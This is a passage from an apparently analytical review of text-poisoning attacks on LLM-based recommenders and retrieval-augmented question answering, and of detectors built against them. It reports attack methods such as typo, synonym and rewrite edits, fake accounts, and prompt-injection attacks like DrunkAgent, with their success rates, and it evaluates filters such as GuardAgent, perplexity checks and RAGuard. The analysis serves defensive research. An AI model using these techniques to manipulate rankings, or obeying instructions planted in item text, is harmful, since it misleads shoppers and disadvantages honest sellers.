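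The resource study also rates emotional edits "high" for stealth, neighbour and chain edits "medium", and trigger edits "low". Nazary and colleagues call these ratings approximate. They derive them from accuracy and attack success and explain how noticeable each kind of wording is likely to be, but they report no ratings from readers. If the ratings are right, they weaken the argument that stealthy edits are effective, because trigger edits were the only kind that usually increased exposure in the promotion tests, doing so in five of six comparisons. Chain edits increased exposure in only two of six, although the study rates their impact on promotion "high".

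### How far the results carry

None of the three papers reports error bars or repeated runs. A sample of more than 120 users would make the results more reliable, and so would more films. Appearances are not independent, since one film that suits many tastes can account for a large share of them. If a single popular film produced 50 of the 114 appearances in the LLaMA3 baseline, the result would depend heavily on the outcome for that film.

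The two description studies share a dataset, three kinds of edit and two families of encoder, so each is a rough check on the other. They have 12 matching comparisons at the retrieval stage. The average rank moved in the same direction in nine of them, but in eight of those it moved against the attacker. The only attack that worked in both studies was promotion by chain edits with OpenAI embeddings. Average rank is a flawed measure, as the counts show, but it is the only one the two studies share.

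The studies also differ on whether promoting or demoting items is easier. In *Poison-RAG*, attackers could demote popular films but not promote obscure ones. In the *Stealthy* study, promotion worked fairly often, but demotion almost never did. In the resource study, which was easier depended on the encoder. Tags and descriptions are different kinds of text, so the first result doesn't strictly contradict the others, but no simple rule about which items are vulnerable holds across all three.

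Nobody outside the Bari group appears to have published a replication. The university's repository listed no Scopus citations for the *Stealthy* paper by Nazary and colleagues in January 2026, and six for *Poison-RAG* in May. The resource study appeared at GENNEXT@SIGIR'25, a workshop with double-blind peer review. Both description papers report only MovieLens results, although the *Stealthy* paper mentions tests on other datasets that it left out for lack of space.

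In related experiments, the direction of the effect also depended on the model. *E-GEO* (2025) had seven language models rewrite product descriptions to rank higher, then tested the results on five re-rankers. Rewrites by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved rankings by an average of 0.56 and 0.57 on the study's scale, while rewrites by GPT-4o-mini worsened them with every re-ranker, by an average of 0.36. Longer descriptions did no better than shorter ones. If the choice of rewriting model matters for films too, some of the Bari group's failures could be due to the language model that wrote the edits rather than the type of edit.

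*Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) tested attacks on recommenders that predict a shopper's next choice from past ones. Small edits kept product titles close to the originals but had little effect on the recommendations. Fuller rewrites with relevant product details worked better. The study measured similarity by matching characters, so the result is not direct evidence about a cosine threshold.

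Two more studies tested prompt injection through embedded instructions. These attacks differ from the poisoned descriptions the Bari group studied, but they help show what happens between the stages. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) sent such attacks through a retriever, a re-ranker and a language model that recommended products. The retriever removed about 20% of the attack documents, while re-ranking raised the attacks' success by 16.5% on average. *The Injection Paradox* reports that planting an instruction in one of a brand's four documents cut Claude Opus 4.6's recommendations of that brand from 54% to zero in 50 trials. The same instruction increased recommendations by the GPT models in the study.

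## Attack experiments on other language-model recommenders

The Bari group attacked systems in which a general-purpose encoder picks the candidates and a language model makes the final choice. Other recommenders use language models differently. Wang and colleagues distinguish two types in their survey of trustworthy recommendation. In LLM-based recommenders, a language model produces the recommendations from a written version of the user's history. In LLM-enhanced recommenders, it only gives a conventional recommender extra information, such as embeddings of item descriptions.

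Checking an item's text against a reference text works the same way in all these systems, because it needs only the two versions of the text. The geometric limit on score changes applies less widely, because some LLM-based recommenders don't rank by cosine similarity and instead ask the model whether a user would enjoy a product. Attack studies on these systems are still useful because one of them reports how similar the edited texts were to the originals, which the MovieLens studies don't report.

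### Four recommenders and six kinds of edit

*Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports attacks on four recommenders. RecFormer treats each item as a sentence and ranks the whole catalogue, which makes it the closest of the four to a text retriever. P5 turns several recommendation tasks into text generation. TALLRec prompts a language model tuned on recommendation data to answer yes or no to whether a user would enjoy a product. CoLLM uses the same yes-or-no question but also gives the model embeddings learned from user behaviour.

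The data came from Amazon reviews of beauty products, toys and sports goods, with 11,924 to 18,357 items in each set. Zhang and colleagues chose 10% of the items at random as targets and edited only their titles, after the recommenders had finished training.

They tried six kinds of edit. The simplest appended words of praise such as "excellent", and another used ChatGPT to rewrite the title to make it more attractive. The other four were automated attacks from earlier research on text classifiers. DeepWordBug introduces typos, and PuncAttack inserts punctuation. TextFooler, whose edits Morris and colleagues had people rate, substitutes synonyms. BertAttack replaces words with others that a language model finds plausible in context. These four attacks test changes on the recommender and keep the ones that work, whereas the praise and the ChatGPT rewrites were written without any feedback.

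These are the averages for sports goods with RecFormer. Exposure is the share of users who have the item among their top 50.

| Edit | Similarity to original | ROUGE | Perplexity | Exposure | Change in exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2,159 | 0.00282 | |
| Appended praise | 0.896 | 0.869 | 4,377 | 0.00242 | −14.4% |
| ChatGPT rewrite | 0.794 | 0.499 | 1,771 | 0.00293 | +3.9% |
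| DeepWordBug | 0.702 | 0.451 | 5,595 | 0.01488 | +427.2% |
| PuncAttack | 0.857 | 0.635 | 2,411 | 0.01138 | +303.3% |
| TextFooler | 0.758 | 0.575 | 2,071 | 0.01547 | +448.2% |
| BertAttack | 0.850 | 0.679 | 7,760 | 0.01371 | +385.8% |

TextFooler's edits increased the number of users whose recommendation lists included an average target item from about 100 to about 550, out of 35,598. Fake accounts, the older method of attack, had little effect by comparison. In the toys data, adding 1,000 fake users raised exposure on a fine-tuned RecFormer only from 0.00422 to 0.00481.

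### What a threshold would catch

The other two datasets show the same mismatch between similarity and exposure.

| Edit | Beauty: similarity | Beauty: change in exposure | Toys: similarity | Toys: change in exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appended praise | 0.939 | −15.2% | 0.880 | 0.0% |
| ChatGPT rewrite | 0.822 | +27.2% | 0.793 | +24.7% |
| DeepWordBug | 0.806 | +365.4% | 0.697 | +263.5% |
| PuncAttack | 0.881 | +260.8% | 0.862 | +182.9% |
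| TextFooler | 0.816 | +520.4% | 0.714 | +408.8% |
| BertAttack | 0.863 | +490.0% | 0.854 | +215.6% |

If a platform had applied a threshold of 0.80 and every edit had scored the average for its type, the check would have flagged DeepWordBug and TextFooler on sports goods and toys but passed PuncAttack and BertAttack. On beauty products, it would have passed all four, including the edits that raised exposure sixfold. It would also have flagged the ChatGPT rewrites on sports goods, which gained only 3.9%.

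A threshold of 0.89 would have flagged all four automated attacks on all three datasets. It would also have flagged every ChatGPT rewrite, which is the closest thing in the study to an ordinary marketing edit. On the toys dataset, it would also have flagged the appended praise, which had no effect on exposure.

Similarity gives some indication of how much an attack gains. Among the four automated attacks on sports goods and toys, the two with the lowest similarity produced the two largest gains. The ChatGPT rewrites break this pattern because they changed the titles about as much as TextFooler did, but TextFooler gained 19 times as much on beauty products.

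Perplexity would have been no better at detecting the attacks. On sports goods, appending praise to the titles doubled their average perplexity but reduced exposure, while TextFooler's edits lowered perplexity slightly. Unedited toy titles had an average perplexity of 4,060, compared with 961 for beauty titles edited by TextFooler, so a single threshold could not work for both categories.

### Why equally similar edits had different effects

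A similarity score measures how far an edited title is from the original, but not whether the edit brings it closer to users' tastes. The automated attacks could use the recommender's feedback to search for changes that helped the attack, while ChatGPT rewrote titles without that feedback.

Zhang and colleagues tested titles that TextFooler had fitted to one recommender on other recommenders. Titles fitted to TALLRec also worked on CoLLM, and vice versa, since both systems use the language model LLaMA. But titles fitted to RecFormer reduced items' exposure on TALLRec and CoLLM across all three datasets, and titles fitted to either of those reduced exposure on RecFormer. The similarity score between an original title and its edited version is the same whichever recommender uses them, yet the same edit could increase exposure on one recommender and reduce it on another.

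The printed examples suggest another reason. For a toy called "Little People Surprise Sounds Fun Park", all four automated attacks altered the word "People", part of the product line's name. Swapping two of its letters raised exposure from 1.1% to 7.0% of users, as much as replacing the word with "Inhabitants". The increase seems to have come more from losing the name than from what replaced it. A seller might well accept a typo for six times the exposure, though shoppers who search for the product by name may no longer find it.

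### Which encoder gave the scores

Zhang and colleagues don't name the encoder they used to compute their similarity scores. According to their appendix, they constrained TextFooler with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a general-purpose model, and required an angular similarity of at least 0.84. Angular similarity is usually defined as 1 minus the angle between two embeddings divided by 180°. Under that definition, the threshold allows an angle of up to 28.8°, which is a cosine similarity of at least 0.876.

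TextFooler's reported average similarity scores with RecFormer range from 0.714 to 0.816. If every edit had met the printed limit, these averages could not have come from the encoder and comparison used to enforce it. Either a second encoder produced the reported scores, or the software did not apply the limit to whole titles. If there was a second encoder, every edit would pass a threshold of 0.80 with the first encoder, but the average score from the second would be below 0.80 on two of the three datasets.

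Like the Bari group's limit of 0.80, the limit on TextFooler restricted the attacker, and the study did not test it as a detector.

### Averages, short titles and many queries

The study gives average scores for each kind of edit, so readers can't calculate a detection rate. An average of 0.85 could mean that nearly every edit passes a threshold of 0.80, or that a third of them fail it. The study also included no honest edits from which to calculate a false-positive rate.

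The averages also don't show how exposure gains differed between items. The target for the automated attacks on RecFormer was a five-percentage-point increase in each item's exposure. TextFooler's average gain on sports goods was 1.3 points, so if no edit lowered an item's exposure, at most about a quarter of the titles reached the target.

The number of items an attacker promotes at once also matters. If all 1,210 targets in the beauty catalogue had kept their TextFooler gains at the same time, they would have filled about 34 of the 50 places in an average user's list. Zhang and colleagues probably measured each item's exposure with the other titles unedited. The gains would shrink if many sellers used the same method, because their items would compete for the same places.

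Titles are much shorter than descriptions. TextFooler changed an average of 3.4 words in the sports titles, and the altered titles had a ROUGE score of 0.575, which suggests the titles were about eight words long. An edit budget of 10% would not allow even one changed word in such a title, so it would block almost all of these attacks and almost every honest correction. In a long description, three changed words would affect the similarity score much less, and probably the recommendation too.

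The attacks on RecFormer also needed a lot of feedback, averaging between 33 and 209 queries per title depending on the method and dataset. Each query measured exposure across a random 10% of users, but a seller can't normally inspect thousands of other people's recommendations. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that querying a large live system would be difficult. A seller who tried one new title a day would need almost three months to match TextFooler's average of 87.5 queries on sports goods, and would leave a conspicuous series of edits in the platform's records. An attacker who can download the same model could test titles privately instead.

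### Fine-tuning and the other recommenders

The RecFormer results above are for a general version that had not been trained on the three datasets. Training it on those datasets reduced TextFooler's gains to between 303% and 337%, still a large effect. The ChatGPT rewrites stopped working almost entirely, with a gain of 0.8% on sports goods and losses of 17.7% on beauty products and 8.6% on toys. The Bari group's emotional edits also often failed to promote films.

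Popular items gained more exposure than unpopular ones under all four automated attacks on all three datasets. On beauty products, for example, TextFooler raised the exposure of the 150 most popular items by 2.4 percentage points and that of the 150 least popular by 1.5. These attacks could therefore strengthen a recommender's existing bias towards popular products.

The other three recommenders could not rank the whole catalogue in this study, so Zhang and colleagues measured the average predicted probability that a user would interact with the item. TextFooler raised this probability by 22% to 204% on P5 and by 28% to 205% on TALLRec. The detailed table for CoLLM repeats P5's figures row by row, apparently by mistake, but in a separate comparison with fake-account attacks, TextFooler raised CoLLM's probability from 0.578 to 0.656 on sports goods and from 0.225 to 0.387 on beauty products.

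RecFormer's results are the better evidence about exposure, because an item with a higher probability may still rank below its competitors.

### Rewriting titles as a defence

Zhang and colleagues also tested a defence that needs no reference text. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo to correct possible spelling, grammar and word-substitution errors in the attacked titles, then remeasured exposure on RecFormer. On sports goods, exposure fell from 0.01488 to 0.00349 under the DeepWordBug attack, but only from 0.01547 to 0.01510 under TextFooler. The table gives the share of each attack's exposure gain that the rewriting removed.

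| Attack | Sports goods | Beauty | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 94% | 92% | 90% |
| PuncAttack | 86% | 88% | 77% |
| TextFooler | 3% | 35% | 20% |
| BertAttack | 28% | 29% | 24% |

A language model can easily repair a typo because the intended word is still recognisable, but it has more trouble with a wrong word that is spelled correctly. TextFooler changed "Smart Tablet" to "Canny Table" in the title of a children's toy, which raised the toy's exposure from 0.8% to 7.7% of users. The defence then changed the phrase to "Canine Table", and exposure fell only to 7.6%.

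A platform with a stored reference text could restore the original title, which would undo all four attacks. The rewriting is more useful for new items, which have no earlier version. But Zhang and colleagues applied it only to attacked titles, so its effect on honest ones is unknown. A model told to look for errors might "correct" an unusual brand name or a model number.

### Rewriting the whole text

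Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ID-Free Not Risk-Free*, reached a different conclusion about small edits. They studied recommenders that build item and user representations from text instead of identification numbers. In a first test on Amazon beauty products, they used TextFooler and a similar method, TextBugger, to try to promote items that the system almost never recommended. After the edits, at most 0.1% of users had one of these items among their top 50 recommendations.

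Their explanation is that the recommender processes the text further after the language model encodes it, and this step tends to be insensitive to small changes. The choice of targets may also have contributed, since an item with almost no exposure must rise far in the rankings to be recommended. But the choice of targets can't easily explain the whole difference, because even the 150 least popular beauty products in Zhang and colleagues' study gained 1.5 percentage points. The recommenders also differed, and the two attacks may not have had the same amount of feedback.

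Wang and colleagues concluded that an attacker who controls an item's text has no reason to keep the edit small. In their text simulation attack, several language-model agents rewrite the whole text to resemble that of popular items, then refine it using limited feedback from the recommender. The attack has a similar aim to the Bari group's neighbour edits but uses no similarity threshold or edit budget.

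A similarity threshold would probably flag many of these rewrites, along with legitimate ones by copywriters or ChatGPT. But if the popular items are similar to the target, the rewritten text may stay fairly close to the original in meaning.

To counter the attack, Wang and colleagues propose RewriteDetection, which splits an item's text in two and has a language model predict the second part from the first. It then compares the prediction with the real text in meaning and in effect on recommendations. A close match in meaning suggests a language model wrote the text, and the effect on recommendations is supposed to show whether the text promotes the item.

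The second comparison is essential on a marketplace such as Amazon, where machine-written titles are becoming normal. RewriteDetection also needs enough text for a meaningful prediction, and half of an eight-word title gives the model very little text to work from.

### Promotion without knowing the prompt

*Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* gave the attacker less information. The attacker could query the recommender a limited number of times but did not know its instructions, internal probabilities or parameters. The attack, called PUDA, first trains a smaller model to imitate the recommender. It then uses this copy to help rewrite the target item's title and to generate plausible purchase histories for fake accounts.

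The researchers tested five very unpopular targets on each of three datasets. They measured the hit ratio, the share of recommendation lists with a target in the top 50.

| Attack | Beauty products | Books | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.032% | 0.000% | 0.084% |
| DeepWordBug, titles only | 0.032% | 0.019% | 0.127% |
| PuncAttack, titles only | 0.024% | 0.066% | 0.127% |
| TextFooler, titles only | 0.016% | 0.059% | 0.106% |
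| BertAttack, titles only | 0.020% | 0.038% | 0.095% |
| PUDA, titles and fake accounts | 0.093% | 0.066% | 0.164% |

Changing only the titles had no useful effect on beauty products and small effects elsewhere. The researchers trained the recommender on the edited titles, whereas Zhang and colleagues edited titles after training. A recommender trained on edited titles may partly adapt to them.

PUDA's results look better in relative terms than in absolute ones. If each of the 40,226 users in the beauty dataset counts once, the hit ratio rose from the equivalent of about 13 users to about 37. The attacker could add fake accounts equal to 2% of the user base, or roughly 800. The main results don't include a figure for PUDA's rewritten titles alone, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the text.

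Each rewritten title had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the original, stricter than the Bari group's 0.80, and meet a separate minimum for word overlap. If the attack ran out of attempts, it kept the best title it had found, so some titles may have fallen below the similarity threshold.

In the printed example, the title "Sorme Water Proof Eyebrow Pencil Soft Gray" gained the words "Long-Wearing" and a weight of 0.04 oz. These details may be true or invented. The study's better result for this title also includes the effect of fake accounts.

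### Deleting words and changing the image

In *C3H*, Guan, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that deletes and reorders words in the item text without adding any, then crops or adjusts the product image to emphasise the same features. The attacker plans the edits with CLIP, a publicly available model that compares text and images, and never queries the recommender.

The edited texts stayed close to the originals' wording, with ROUGE scores of 94 out of 100 on a set of short videos and 82 on beauty products. The attack also had to keep text similarity in CLIP at or above 0.18, but that threshold is too low to be good evidence that the meaning survived.

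An edit that only deletes words can still mislead. The method marks common function words and negative words for deletion unless they belong to a feature selected for emphasis. Many standard lists of function words include "not", so "not dishwasher safe" could become "dishwasher safe". The probe tests suggest that an encoder might give such a reversal a high similarity score.

With the main recommender, VIP5, the full attack put the target videos in the top 20 for 27% of users, up from zero. But the test ranked items within a pool of 99 candidates, so random placement would put a target in the top 20 about 20% of the time. The rise from zero is also less impressive than it sounds because Guan and colleagues chose targets that started with no exposure, so almost any disturbance could only increase their exposure.

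The paper's own comparisons give little sign that deleting and reordering words did much by itself, although combining these edits with image changes worked better than either alone. Fake accounts with randomly chosen interactions brought the same videos to about 17%, and the text edits alone brought them to 18%. On beauty products, the text edits alone reached 1.3% or 1.5%, depending on the prompt, against 1.2% and 1.7% for the random accounts.

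Guan and colleagues also tried three anomaly checks, each set to reject 5% to 10% of unaltered items. None reduced the full attack's exposure on the video dataset by more than 0.4 percentage points. There were only nine target videos, and blocking one with average exposure would have lowered the total by about three points, so the checks probably blocked none. However, a check that caught a quarter of such attacks would still miss all nine about 8% of the time. The three checks looked for unusual content and did not compare listings with their earlier versions. Guan and colleagues suggest monitoring edits to listings as a possible defence but did not test it.

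## Tests of detectors on altered item text and poisoned documents

Yang and colleagues tested detectors more broadly than Guan and colleagues did. In the GuardAgent study, they measured how well seven detectors distinguished altered product titles and business names from unaltered ones. They report a detection rate and a false-positive rate for each detector, which the attack studies do not. As far as they know, theirs is the first systematic study of how to detect promotion attacks on LLM-based recommenders.

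### How GuardAgent learns its rules

In GuardAgent, a language model checks item text against a written list of rules, and GuardAgent rewrites the list when the model makes mistakes. A language model also drafts the first version of the list, which covers patterns such as odd spelling, exaggerated claims and false urgency.

During training, GPT-3.5-turbo receives pairs of texts, an original and its poisoned version, and has to pick the poisoned one. It looks for suspicious patterns, matches them to the rules, and gives a decision with a short explanation. The software compares the decision with the correct answer and stores the mistakes.

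After three mistakes, GPT-5 receives the three pairs and the faulty explanations. For each pair, it identifies which harmless pattern caused the false alarm and which sign of tampering the detector overlooked. It then looks for patterns that recur across the mistakes and revises the rules, preferably by narrowing an existing rule instead of adding one.

After training, GPT-5 acts as the detector and judges one text at a time, without seeing the original. It receives the final rules and the three most similar training texts, each labelled honest or poisoned. GuardAgent finds those three texts by cosine similarity, using the small encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2. A reference check might use the same encoder to compare an edited text with its original, but GuardAgent never makes that comparison.

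The labelled examples helped at least as much as the revised rules. On Amazon titles, the language model caught 75% of poisoned texts with the first list of rules, 81% with the revised list, and 88% with the revised list and the examples. On Yelp the figures were 48%, 54% and 68%. The detector did worse when GPT-5 revised the rules after every error. The complete system then caught 67% on Amazon and 49% on Yelp, less than the 79% and 65% caught with examples alone.

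### What each detector caught

Yang and colleagues randomly chose a tenth of the 10,620 musical instruments and accessories in the Amazon data as targets. They targeted all 1,318 businesses in the Yelp sample. They used the six kinds of edit that Zhang, Liu and colleagues had tried on RecFormer and other recommenders: typos, inserted punctuation, two forms of word substitution, appended praise and ChatGPT rewrites. Yang's team trained on 70% of the pairs and tested on the rest, with equal numbers for each attack.

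Four of the six competing detectors were language models with simpler instructions. The other two were a perplexity check and RoBERTa, a small language model that the researchers trained to classify the texts.

| Detector | Amazon: detection rate | Amazon: false-positive rate | Yelp: detection rate | Yelp: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, task instruction only | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
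| Language model with random examples | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| Language model with similar examples | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| Language model with fixed rules | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Trained RoBERTa | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Perplexity | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| GuardAgent | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.01 |

The perplexity check flagged poisoned texts hardly more often than clean ones. A looser threshold would have caught more poisoned texts but also raised more false alarms.

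GuardAgent did well on typos, punctuation, praise and rewrites, but worst on word substitutions. A substituted word is spelled correctly and is often plausible in a title, especially in a business name, where almost any word can occur. This weakness matters because TextFooler, one of the two substitution attacks, produced the largest exposure gain on all three product datasets that Zhang, Liu and colleagues used.

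Yang and colleagues also tested GuardAgent on DrunkAgent, an attack that was not in its training data. DrunkAgent puts commands to the recommender's language model into an item's description, and the printed example marks them with capitals and rows of exclamation marks. GuardAgent caught every case with almost no false alarms. Its printed explanation cites rules about abnormal punctuation, promotional wording and vague claims, all of which it could have learned from the other attacks.

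That result is weak evidence about how well GuardAgent detects unfamiliar attacks in general, because a moderator would notice this attack immediately. A harder test would have been to train GuardAgent on typos and praise, for example, and then test it on word substitutions.

### One poisoned text in 1,000

Half of the texts in the test were poisoned. The share on a real marketplace is unknown but probably far lower. If it is, most of the texts the detector flags would be clean, even if its false positive and false negative rates stayed the same.

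Suppose a marketplace has 100,000 texts and one in 1,000 is poisoned. With its Amazon detection rate of 88% and false-positive rate of 3%, GuardAgent would flag 88 of the 100 poisoned texts and about 2,997 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only about 3% of the 3,085 flags would be correct, compared with 97% in the balanced test.

| Share of texts poisoned | Correct flags at the Amazon rates | Correct flags at the Yelp rates |
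|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 97% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 77% | 88% |
| 1 in 100 | 23% | 41% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 0.7% |

GuardAgent would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09%, at the same detection rate, for half of its flags to be correct when one text in 1,000 is poisoned. To measure a rate that low, a researcher would have to run the detector on about 3,400 honest texts without a false alarm, by the formula for the smallest usable sample. Yang and colleagues give their rates to two decimal places but don't report how many texts they tested.

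The low base rate also changes which detector looks best. Yang and colleagues criticise several detectors, including the language model with fixed rules, for calling nearly everything honest. On Yelp, that model caught 48% of poisoned texts, and its precision, the share of its flags that were correct, rounded to 1.00, which means at most one false alarm for every 199 correct flags. With one poisoned text in 1,000, at least 17% of its flags would be correct. For GuardAgent on the same data, the figure would be at most 12%, even with the lowest false-positive rate that rounding allows. A platform with few reviewers might reasonably prefer the fixed-rule model, even though it misses more poisoned texts. But if the test set was small, one or two texts could account for the difference.

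GuardAgent may be more useful as a second check on texts that another method has flagged, because poison is more common among them. In an invented review queue of 10 poisoned edits and about 100 honest ones, it would flag roughly nine poisoned edits and three honest ones, so about three in four of its flags would be correct. This assumes that it makes as few errors on queued edits as on ordinary titles. It may well make more, since an honest edit that changes a text a lot could also read like an advertisement.

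### What the test leaves open

All the honest texts in the study were unedited originals. A detector on a marketplace would also have to judge honest edits, and the study doesn't report a false-positive rate for those. The study also labels every successful ChatGPT rewrite of a title as poisoned. A seller who asks ChatGPT for a clearer title, without trying to influence the recommender, could get much the same text, and GuardAgent's training would lead it to flag that text.

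Yang and colleagues included only attacks that had succeeded in getting an item shown to more users. This makes sense if the aim is to stop harm, but a platform would also receive failed attempts, and the detection rate for those is unknown. They also left out items with too little text to alter without changing the meaning. Apart from the DrunkAgent test, every altered text was a title or a business name, so detection of subtle edits to long descriptions has not been measured.

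No detector in the study compared a text with its original, which is the most important omission for a platform that stores reference texts. The researchers could have added such a baseline with little extra work, since they had both versions of every item and used them together in training. Even a simple list of words changed from the original would show that "Full Size" had become "Full Waist" in the guitar kit's title, although it would not distinguish such a change from an honest correction.

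Some of the detectors may have accidentally had a reference text. If the same product appeared in the training data for one attack and in the test data for another, the retrieved examples could have included its original title, labelled honest. Yang and colleagues write that targets varied across attacks, but they don't rule out this overlap. The overlap would have favoured GuardAgent and the language model given similar examples, which had the two highest detection rates on both datasets.

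The study did not test GuardAgent against titles written to evade it. Its rules are in plain English, which helps staff audit its decisions, but a seller with a leaked copy would know exactly what to avoid. A seller could also follow every rule cited in the printed explanation and still lie. For example, changing "12 hours" to "24 hours" in a water bottle's description adds no odd punctuation, praise or vagueness.

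Yang and colleagues recommend human review for decisions with serious consequences, because false alarms can hurt honest merchants. At the Amazon rates, if one text in 1,000 were poisoned, reviewers would read 35 flagged texts for each poisoned one.

### The missing test of a similarity threshold

Nobody appears to have published a test of a similarity threshold on a mixture of honest and poisoned edits to item text. Neither the Bari group nor Zhang, Liu and colleagues included honest edits.

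The closest measurement of ordinary edits comes from *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025), a study of how to detect machine-written peer reviews. The researchers had a language model edit human reviews at four levels of intensity. The average cosine similarity between the edited reviews and their originals was 0.984 for minimal edits, 0.926 for moderate ones, 0.862 for extensive ones and 0.680 for the heaviest.

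None of those edits were attacks, but the four automated attacks on product titles had average similarities between 0.70 and 0.88, the same range as the heavier half of the edits. A platform can't use this comparison to set a threshold, because reviews are much longer than titles and the two studies may have used different encoders. The comparison does suggest that a threshold low enough to pass a thorough honest rewrite would also pass many attacks, which is consistent with the probe tests on single sentences.

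A proper test could use Yang and colleagues' pairs as its poisoned examples, but a marketplace would have to provide honest edits for the same kinds of product from its own records.

### Why inserted documents are a different problem

Most published tests of text filters come from retrieval-augmented question answering, where a system looks up documents and a language model answers from them. In PoisonedRAG, the best-known attack, the attacker uses a language model to write passages that support a wrong answer to a particular question, then adds them to the database. Researchers usually insert five passages for each question.

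An inserted document has no earlier version, so a filter has to compare it with other documents or look for signs in the text itself. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025) state that their attacker can add passages but can't change or delete existing ones. On a marketplace, the closest parallel is a new listing, whereas a seller's edit replaces text that the platform already has.

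Question answering also has a protection that recommendation lacks, because several unpoisoned documents often give the same right answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* by adding correct documents to the database. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, PoisonedRAG succeeded 62% of the time with the original database, 11% after a medium expansion and 3% after a large one. A catalogue usually has only one description of each water bottle, so if that description is false, there are no others to contradict it. The other candidates are different products, and a user could be happy with several of them.

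The attacks also have different goals. A poisoned document has to match one question and promote one answer, while a poisoned description can succeed by slightly raising an item's rank for thousands of users, without containing a false statement. Success and detection rates from question answering therefore can't substitute for rates on item text, though the experiments show how particular kinds of filter fail.

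### Perplexity filters on fluent documents

Perplexity worked no better as a detector on documents than on titles. Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested 13 attacks against seven defences. On Natural Questions, a perplexity filter changed each attack's success rate by at most four percentage points, and the two largest changes were increases.

Choudhary and colleagues tested a version that removes the passage with the highest perplexity from every set of ten. It reduced the success rate of planted instructions in all nine combinations of language model and dataset, in one case from 73% to 6%. But it made fluent false passages more successful in 15 of 18 comparisons, mostly by a few points. A language model wrote those passages, so the filter probably removed an unpoisoned passage instead.

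Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, found that a perplexity filter could do worse than guessing. Against the PoisonedRAG attack on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, the filter flagged 41% of the poisoned documents and 70% of the clean ones.

RAGuard, a method from Cheng and colleagues, retrieves 15 documents instead of five so that clean ones remain after filtering. It splits each document in two and measures the perplexity of each half, then flags the document if the two perplexities differ unusually or if either is very high. Because an attacker wants the document to match the question, RAGuard also flags documents that are unusually similar to the question. Cheng and colleagues report detection rates above 91% and false-positive rates of 3% to 10% on three standard datasets and four attacks.

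Those figures conflict with the paper's tests of the separate filters. RAGuard removes a document if any one of its filters flags it, so the full method must flag every honest document that a reduced version flags. But a version without the high-perplexity check flagged 40% of honest documents on Natural Questions, against 2.8% for the full method. On MS-MARCO, a set of search-engine questions, the perplexity filters alone caught 65% of poisoned documents and the similarity filter alone caught 20%. Together they could catch at most 85%, but the paper reports 92%. If all versions used the same documents and cutoffs, some of these numbers are wrong.

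The description of the similarity filter is also puzzling. Cheng and colleagues compare 1,000 randomly chosen documents with the question and set the cutoff at the similarity that 2.5% of them exceed. In a database of millions, nearly all of the 15 closest documents should exceed that cutoff, whether or not they are poisoned, so the software presumably sets it in some other way. The filter would work poorly in recommenders anyway, because their retrievers are designed to find items that closely match a user's tastes.

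### Clustering, voting and their cost to honest text

TrustRAG groups the retrieved documents by cosine similarity and word overlap, then has a language model assess the groups and remove suspicious documents. Grouping is sensible because five passages written to support the same wrong answer tend to resemble each other. In Zhang, Xin and colleagues' benchmark on Natural Questions, TrustRAG was the most effective defence and cut the success rate of every attack to 6% or less.

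TrustRAG blocks attacks partly by discarding a lot of clean text. When Cheng and colleagues tested it, it caught over 90% of the poisoned documents but also removed between 52% and 74% of the clean ones, depending on the attack and dataset. With no attack under way, it still removed 21% to 47%. Cheng and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but the benchmark results also suggest that TrustRAG removes useful text. Under one attack, Phantom, the undefended system hardly ever retrieved the poisoned documents and answered 99% of the questions correctly. Adding TrustRAG lowered this to 82%.

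A question-answering system can often tolerate such losses because the remaining documents may contain the same answer. But if a marketplace hides an honest seller's listing, no other document can replace it. The grouping would also help little when one seller edits one description, although it might help against a seller who posts many near-identical listings.

In another defence, Certified Robust RAG, the language model answers from each passage separately, and the system keeps the keywords supported by more passages than the attacker could have planted. Choudhary and colleagues combined this defence with their own filter, and attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time on average. But the combination could lower accuracy. With Mistral-7B and multiple-choice questions about current news, the filter alone gave 79% correct answers under planted instructions, and the combination gave 58%. Certified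 Robust RAG also requires running the model once for every passage.

### Reading the model's attention

Choudhary and colleagues' filter measures how much the language model relies on each passage, regardless of its wording. As the model writes each word of an answer, it assigns weights, called attention, to the words of its input. The filter adds up the weights each passage receives over the whole answer and converts the totals to shares. If the shares are too uneven, it removes the passage with the largest share. Choudhary and colleagues reason that one false passage among ten can change the answer only if it has far more influence than the others.

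In attacks that had worked on the undefended system, the filter removed the poisoned passage 86% of the time on average, ranging from 47% to 100% depending on the model, dataset and attack. When no passage was poisoned, it removed one from 24% of the sets. Each set had ten passages and the filter could remove at most one, so it removed about 2.4% of clean passages. Accuracy without an attack fell by an average of 4 to 6 percentage points. The filter needs access to a model's internal values, so when the closed GPT-4o generated the answers, the researchers used attention weights from a smaller open model.

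The method depends on assumptions that don't hold in recommendation. Choudhary and colleagues assume that the honest passages agree on the answer and that at least two of them support it. They also assume that the attacker wants particular words in the answer, and they leave other goals, such as changing its style, to future work. A recommender model that picks ten items from 50 should pay more attention to the ones that suit the user, so uneven attention could be a sign of poison or of a good match.

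### Attackers who adapt

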